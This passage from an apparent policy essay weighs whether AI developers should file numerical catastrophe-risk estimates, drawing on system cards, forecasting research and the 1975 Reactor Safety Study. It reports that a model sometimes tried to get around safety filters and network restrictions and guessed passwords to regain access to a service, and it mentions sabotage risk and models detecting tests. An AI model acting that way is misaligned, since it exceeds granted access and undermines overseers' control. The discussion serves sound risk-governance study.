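Recording the number internally would help staff compare dangers and notice a hundredfold gap between two thresholds. They would also have to record how much they value the loss and the benefit, because the probability alone doesn't explain the decision. However, a company could make a sound judgment worse by turning it into a number, as the War College officials did.

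Companies act on many beliefs that they have no duty to share, such as sales forecasts, so requiring them to file the estimate with a regulator needs a further reason. One is that a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company, which would justify asking for an estimate even if the company had never made one. A regulator could also combine the developer's information with its own if the developer filed the separate inputs to its estimate. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know more about their models' abilities and use, while governments have intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points.

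The number a developer files might not be the one it acts on, because it has an incentive to file a low figure. A regulator can roughly check the figure against the developer's conduct. If a developer files 1 in a million and values a catastrophe at $10 trillion, halving the risk is worth only $5 million to it. If it has just spent $100 million on a safeguard that only halves the risk, the regulator should ask why. The mismatch wouldn't prove that the developer lied, because it might have been protecting its reputation.

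Justifying a compulsory filing requires evidence that companies won't provide estimates voluntarily. The lack of such numbers in the twelve policies SaferAI scored is some evidence. Legislators would also have to decide that the estimates are worth the anchoring and gaming they could cause. Those effects would be no weaker if someone already had a number in mind.

A law requiring a single probability would apply to every developer, including one whose actual estimate is a wide range or one that decides by a rule about safeguards. Such a developer would have to report a number that played no part in its decision. The law could instead accept ranges, and require a developer that deployed without any estimate to say so and explain what it relied on.

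## Whether a stated number is easier to challenge

A developer that calls its risk "acceptable" gives critics little to argue with. If it reports a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year and shows the calculation, critics can say which input is wrong and by how much. Advocates of a numeric mandate give this reply to all five objections, because outsiders who find an omitted hazard or a misleadingly favorable baseline can demand a better estimate. The strength of the reply depends on whether critics can get a bad number corrected, and how quickly.

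### Asking developers to show their work

Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025) made this argument in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an April post in a series of personal views published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none provided for putting probabilities on anything. They invite any of these companies that think the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low to quantify that belief so that others can criticize it, and they expect the belief to prove poorly justified. They anticipate the objection that people would simply call the numbers wrong, and reply that this is partly the point.

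Supporters of the requirement want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, and how often its tests miss a dangerous ability or raise a false alarm. Each company would also state how much remaining risk it would accept and explain where each number came from.

One of their examples is persuasion. Anthropic's framework said that the company didn't yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments, but it also called for a compelling case that Anthropic had not left out any threat posing a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues think persuasion is an obvious counterexample. The company's lack of understanding was no reason to think the risk was small. If Anthropic had said that the risk was below some percentage, and supported the claim, it would have had a valid reason to leave persuasion out.

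For dangers nobody has thought of, they would accept a guess, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe. They point out that a 20% chance of disaster has very different practical implications from a 0.2% chance. But such a guess is hard to challenge, because there is no calculation behind it to examine.

Collman and colleagues also found gaps in five documents even though these contained almost no probabilities. For example, they inserted "we believe" into sentences that treated a test result as a fact. But they could not show how far each company's view of the risk was from their own.

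A commenter on the 2023 forum post *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* proposed that each company publish a page stating its views on risk. In the commenter's made-up example, a company's leaders put the chance of AI killing over a billion people at about 10%, and the chance of their own AI doing so within five years at about 3%. They also see a 10% chance that an AI system takes over a large part of the world, and a 3% chance that one helps terrorists kill over a billion people.

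Readers could check these figures against one another. If terrorism accounts for 3 points of the 10% and doesn't overlap with takeovers, then takeovers account for at most 7 points. The leaders must therefore think that at least three takeovers in ten would kill fewer than a billion people, and a critic could ask them why.

The commenter would have accepted even optimistic figures, since these would make the disagreement clear. Another participant worried that a company publishing an estimate of 10% would lose customers to a rival that dismissed the danger. Companies could avoid this by publishing simultaneously, although the commenter thought antitrust law might be an obstacle. A mandate would solve the problem by requiring every company to file.

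### What a critic can dispute in "very low"

Developers publish a system card with each new model, describing its abilities and safety test results. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic rated the risk of significantly harmful outcomes from its models' misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". It gave no probability or time period.

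A critic can still dispute the reasons for the rating. One reason is that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, an earlier model. On Anthropic's index of capabilities, Opus 5 scored 162.1, the highest score Anthropic had measured. Claude Mythos 5, another configuration of the same model as Fable 5, scored 161.3, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

Another reason is that Anthropic found few serious problems when it monitored its internal use. Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. After an earlier version was accidentally logged out of a service, it tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. These incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic does not think that occasional actions of this kind, aimed at finishing a user's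 task, reflect significant risk. A critic could answer that 0.01% of 100 million outputs would be 10,000 incidents.

But the critic can't work out how this affects the rating, because Anthropic gives no rule for getting from the rate of incidents to "very low". If monitoring had found twice as many incidents, the rating might have been the same. With a calculation, the critic could double the input and see how much the total changed.

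A rating in words can also hide a trend. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that the risk is rising because AI models' abilities are improving faster than the techniques for aligning them. Anthropic kept its rating of misalignment risk at "very low" over several releases. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 called the risk "very low" but higher than for previous Sonnet models, without saying how much higher. In September 2026 the company rated the risk "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. A reader can't tell from the change in wording whether the estimated risk rose by half or by a factor of 50.

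In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had described alignment risk as "low" where the main text used "very low". The choice of word evidently matters to the company, but nobody outside it could tell how large the error was.

Outsiders have disputed these ratings anyway. The forum essay *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic is sometimes more reassuring than its evidence supports. Its author doubts that some behavioral tests measure what they are supposed to and worries that models can tell when they are being tested, but adds that no single one of these problems shows that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. If Anthropic had given a probability, the author could have said whether these doubts were enough to raise it from, say, 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

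A stated number doesn't help a critic who can't see the data behind it. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic also considers whether AI has doubled the pace of its research progress. It says its internal measures show no sustained doubling, but that it publishes only a limited amount of this data "for competitive reasons". A critic therefore has less evidence for challenging this claim than for challenging the "very low" rating, even though the doubling threshold is a number.

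### How people interpret probability words

A regulator could assign probabilities to words such as "very likely", but readers may still interpret them differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses "very likely" for a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" for one below 10%. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. They reported in 2009 that the volunteers' answers departed from the IPCC's definitions, even when the volunteers had those definitions in front of them.

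Budescu and colleagues repeated the research in 24 countries and 17 languages and published the results in 2014. Readers consistently interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to each term brought their interpretations closer to the IPCC's definitions.

If officials read filings the same way, "very unlikely" would sound more alarming than the developer meant. Such wording would then reassure regulators less than critics fear. But the participants were members of the public reading about climate change, and officials who use a scale every day may learn it better.

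Even readers who know the definitions may find the categories too broad. The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. It would include the system in the example filing, a system 100 times safer and a system nine times more dangerous. Finer categories are possible. In American aviation rules, for example, "extremely improbable" refers to a limit of one in a billion.

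Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when rounded into broad categories. They rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to match common verbal expressions of probability, including those recommended for intelligence analysts. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The loss did not depend on forecasts with extreme probabilities.

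Rounding could be especially damaging to estimates of rare events. If a regulator divided the scale from 0 to 100% into seven equal categories and replaced each estimate with the midpoint of its category, the example filing's estimate of 1 in 1,000 would become 1 in 14. Categories based on factors of ten would avoid this.

The tournament's questions were resolved within a limited time, so the researchers could check whether the extra precision was real. Nobody has comparable evidence that a developer can tell a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe from a 1 in 3,000 risk. Friedman and colleagues' result is a good reason to let forecasters report the numbers they have, but it doesn't show that estimates of catastrophic risk deserve the same trust.

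### Finding where two estimates differ

A calculation can show two people why they disagree. Suppose a critic of the biological attack calculation behind the example filing thinks the risk is 1 in 50, not 1 in 1,000. The critic and the developer compare their inputs, which are all invented:

| Input | Developer | Critic | Critic's figure ÷ developer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable group tries to build a weapon with the system's help | 20% | 25% | 1.25 |
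| The group gets past the safeguards | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| It produces a working weapon | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| An attack kills more than 50 people | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Yearly risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 20 |

The developer and the critic disagree mostly about the safeguards. Using the developer's figure for them would lower the critic's total to 1 in 400, and using the critic's figure would raise the developer's total to 1 in 125. A regulator with limited time would know to look at the safeguards first and not to spend long on the last input, because even raising it from 50% to 100% would only double the total.

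Two people who called the risk "very low" and "too high" could still discover that they disagreed about safeguards. But without numbers, they would find it harder to tell how much disagreement would remain after they settled that question.

### Why critics can't wait for the outcome

Ten incident-free years would barely help to settle whether the developer's 1 in 1,000 per year or a critic's 1 in 100 is right. The chance of a year without an incident is 0.999 on the developer's figure and 0.99 on the critic's. For the record to favor the developer by 20 to 1, the number of incident-free years, *n*, has to satisfy:

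(0.999/0.99)^*n* = 20

*n* = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 331

If five developers had the same risk, and their risks were independent, pooling their records would shorten the wait to about 66 years. An incident in any year would favor the critic by 10 to 1, but more than 50 people would have died.

Some of the inputs are much quicker to test. In the table, the developer thinks attackers get past the safeguards 10% of the time, and the critic thinks 80%. If testers make two independent attempts and both fail, the result favors the developer's figure by about 20 to 1 ((0.9/0.2)² = 20.25). If the critic's figure were 30%, reaching the same odds would take 12 failures in a row. Either test could take weeks instead of centuries, provided the testers were as capable as real attackers.

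Testers can't settle the first input this way. That input is the chance that a capable group tries to build a weapon, and it depends on people whom neither the developer nor the critic can observe.

Developers can also make predictions that come due before a catastrophe does. Suppose a developer files 1 in 1,000 for the coming year, but says the figure would be 1 in 50 for a year with a serious near miss, such as a model copying itself to computers outside the company's control. It can then give such a near miss a probability of at most 5%, because anything higher would push its overall estimate above 1 in 1,000:

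0.001 ÷ 0.02 = 0.05

If the yearly chance of a near miss were 5%, the probability of near misses in at least two of three years would be less than 1%. A regulator that saw this would have strong grounds for rejecting the filing. The developer would have to define a near miss in advance, and someone would have to make sure the developer reported every one.

Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, which could connect such evidence to the total. A Bayesian network maps how events depend on one another, with a probability for each link. Analysts can revise it when new test results or incident reports arrive, but they still need enough data to set the links, and they can't include a hazard that nobody has identified. Since nobody has been able to validate an AI risk model as a whole, a developer's total could still be wrong even if all its inputs passed their tests.

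### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear power provides the fullest example of outsiders challenging an official estimate of catastrophic risk. In October 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, for which a team led by MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen examined two reactors of different types. The team used event trees, which start with a fault such as a broken pipe and follow what happens if each safety system works or fails. It combined these with fault trees, which start with a failure and trace it back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

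Rasmussen's team put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In the summary, the team estimated that, with 100 reactors operating, an accident would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, roughly as often as a meteorite would. It said its probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five.

A study group of the American Physical Society, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, reviewed a draft of the study and found that it greatly understated cancer deaths because it largely left out people's exposure to contaminated land in the months and years after an accident. Rasmussen's team raised its estimates of cancer deaths in the final version. In 1977 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, published a long critique of the finished study.

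After hearings led by Representative Morris Udall, the commission appointed its own review group that year, again with Lewis as chairman. The seven members included Frank von Hippel, a physicist critical of the industry, and Herbert Kouts, who had directed the government's research on reactor safety.

In September 1978, Lewis's group reported that it could not say whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that their margins of error were "greatly understated". It blamed a lack of data, questionable statistics, and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several parts at once.

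When Rasmussen's team didn't know how closely two failures were connected, it sometimes estimated how often they would happen together by taking the geometric mean of the rates for independent and fully linked failures. Suppose two valves each fail 1 time in 1,000. Both fail 1 time in a million if the failures are independent, and 1 time in 1,000 if a single fault always disables both. The geometric mean is about 1 in 32,000. The reviewers saw no good justification for this choice, and they could object to it because the team had disclosed its method.

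The reviewers also complained that the study was inscrutable, because they had trouble following its calculations from beginning to end. This weakens the claim that numbers make a judgment easier to challenge. A member of the public can question the statement that a reactor is safe, but may not know how to question a number derived from thousands of pages of fault trees.

In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It kept the method, which Lewis's group had called sound and recommended using more widely. The commission supported using it where the data were good enough, for example to compare accident sequences or decide which safety problems to address first.

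The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island followed in March. If American power reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, the study's central estimate implied a 2.5% chance of any core melt. At a rate ten times higher, the chance would have been about 22%. One accident can't establish the true rate, and this core melted only partly, but the accident was more evidence that the margin of error had been too narrow.

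The commission later asked the operators of every American nuclear plant to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and they mainly used probabilistic risk assessment to do it. The commission's new study of five plants, published in 1990, drew on panels of experts and dealt with uncertainty much more explicitly.

The critics improved the method and got the government to stop relying on a misleading total, but they did not produce a replacement number that everyone accepted. The government rejected the overall estimate more than three years after publishing it, and in the meantime supporters of nuclear power could quote the comparison with meteorites. An AI developer might release several new models in three years, so a review that slow would concern systems that people had stopped using.

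### Access and standing

Lewis's second group could challenge the reactor estimate effectively because it had the calculations, enough expertise to check them, and an official request to report to the regulator. The Union of Concerned Scientists also had expertise, but the commission did not have to act on its critique. Collman and colleagues want AI developers to publish their estimates, or at least discuss them privately with auditors and regulators who can recognize inadequate work and stop dangerous research.

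Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports have so far met only some of these conditions. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) concluded that misaligned autonomous actions by the company's model Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk. Anthropic gave METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team the full text, including passages it would remove before publication, and asked both whether the removals were appropriate. This gave other readers some protection against Anthropic hiding an inconvenient passage without good reason.

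METR and the internal team both endorsed the overall rating but questioned parts of the argument and evidence. This shows that outsiders with access can criticize a risk assessment that contains no overall probability. But METR and Anthropic could have agreed on "very low" while having very different probabilities in mind, such as 1 in 500 for METR and 1 in 50,000 for Anthropic. Separate numerical estimates would have revealed any such difference, especially if METR had made its own before reading the company's, to avoid anchoring on it.

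The review also came too late to affect the model's release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 but did not finish the main draft for the reviewers until August 20. It edited the report in response to their comments, but the edits clarified the existing situation and added no new safeguards.

Anthropic has since published a report on Claude Opus 4.6 that again called the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". Its separate *Risk Report* (2026), from February, makes its reasoning easier to dispute point by point, because it divides part of its argument about sabotage into numbered claims about subjects such as experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests. A reviewer can reject one claim and ask whether the conclusion still holds. If each claim also had a probability, the reviewer could ask how much the conclusion should change.

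Reviewers also need a standard to judge a filing against. Jackson and colleagues note that the European code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modeling methods but doesn't define the term, and that experts disagree about which methods qualify. A developer accused of using a poor method can therefore reply that nobody has established a better one. A regulator could reduce this problem by specifying acceptable methods and requiring developers to justify any departure from them.

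If the law required only the final figure, critics would have very little to examine. To make the estimate easier to challenge, the law would also have to require the developer to disclose the calculation and the evidence for each input, and to give independent reviewers access to whatever it can't safely publish. The law would also have to set a deadline for the developer to answer criticisms, and let the regulator refuse to rely on the estimate if the answers were inadequate.
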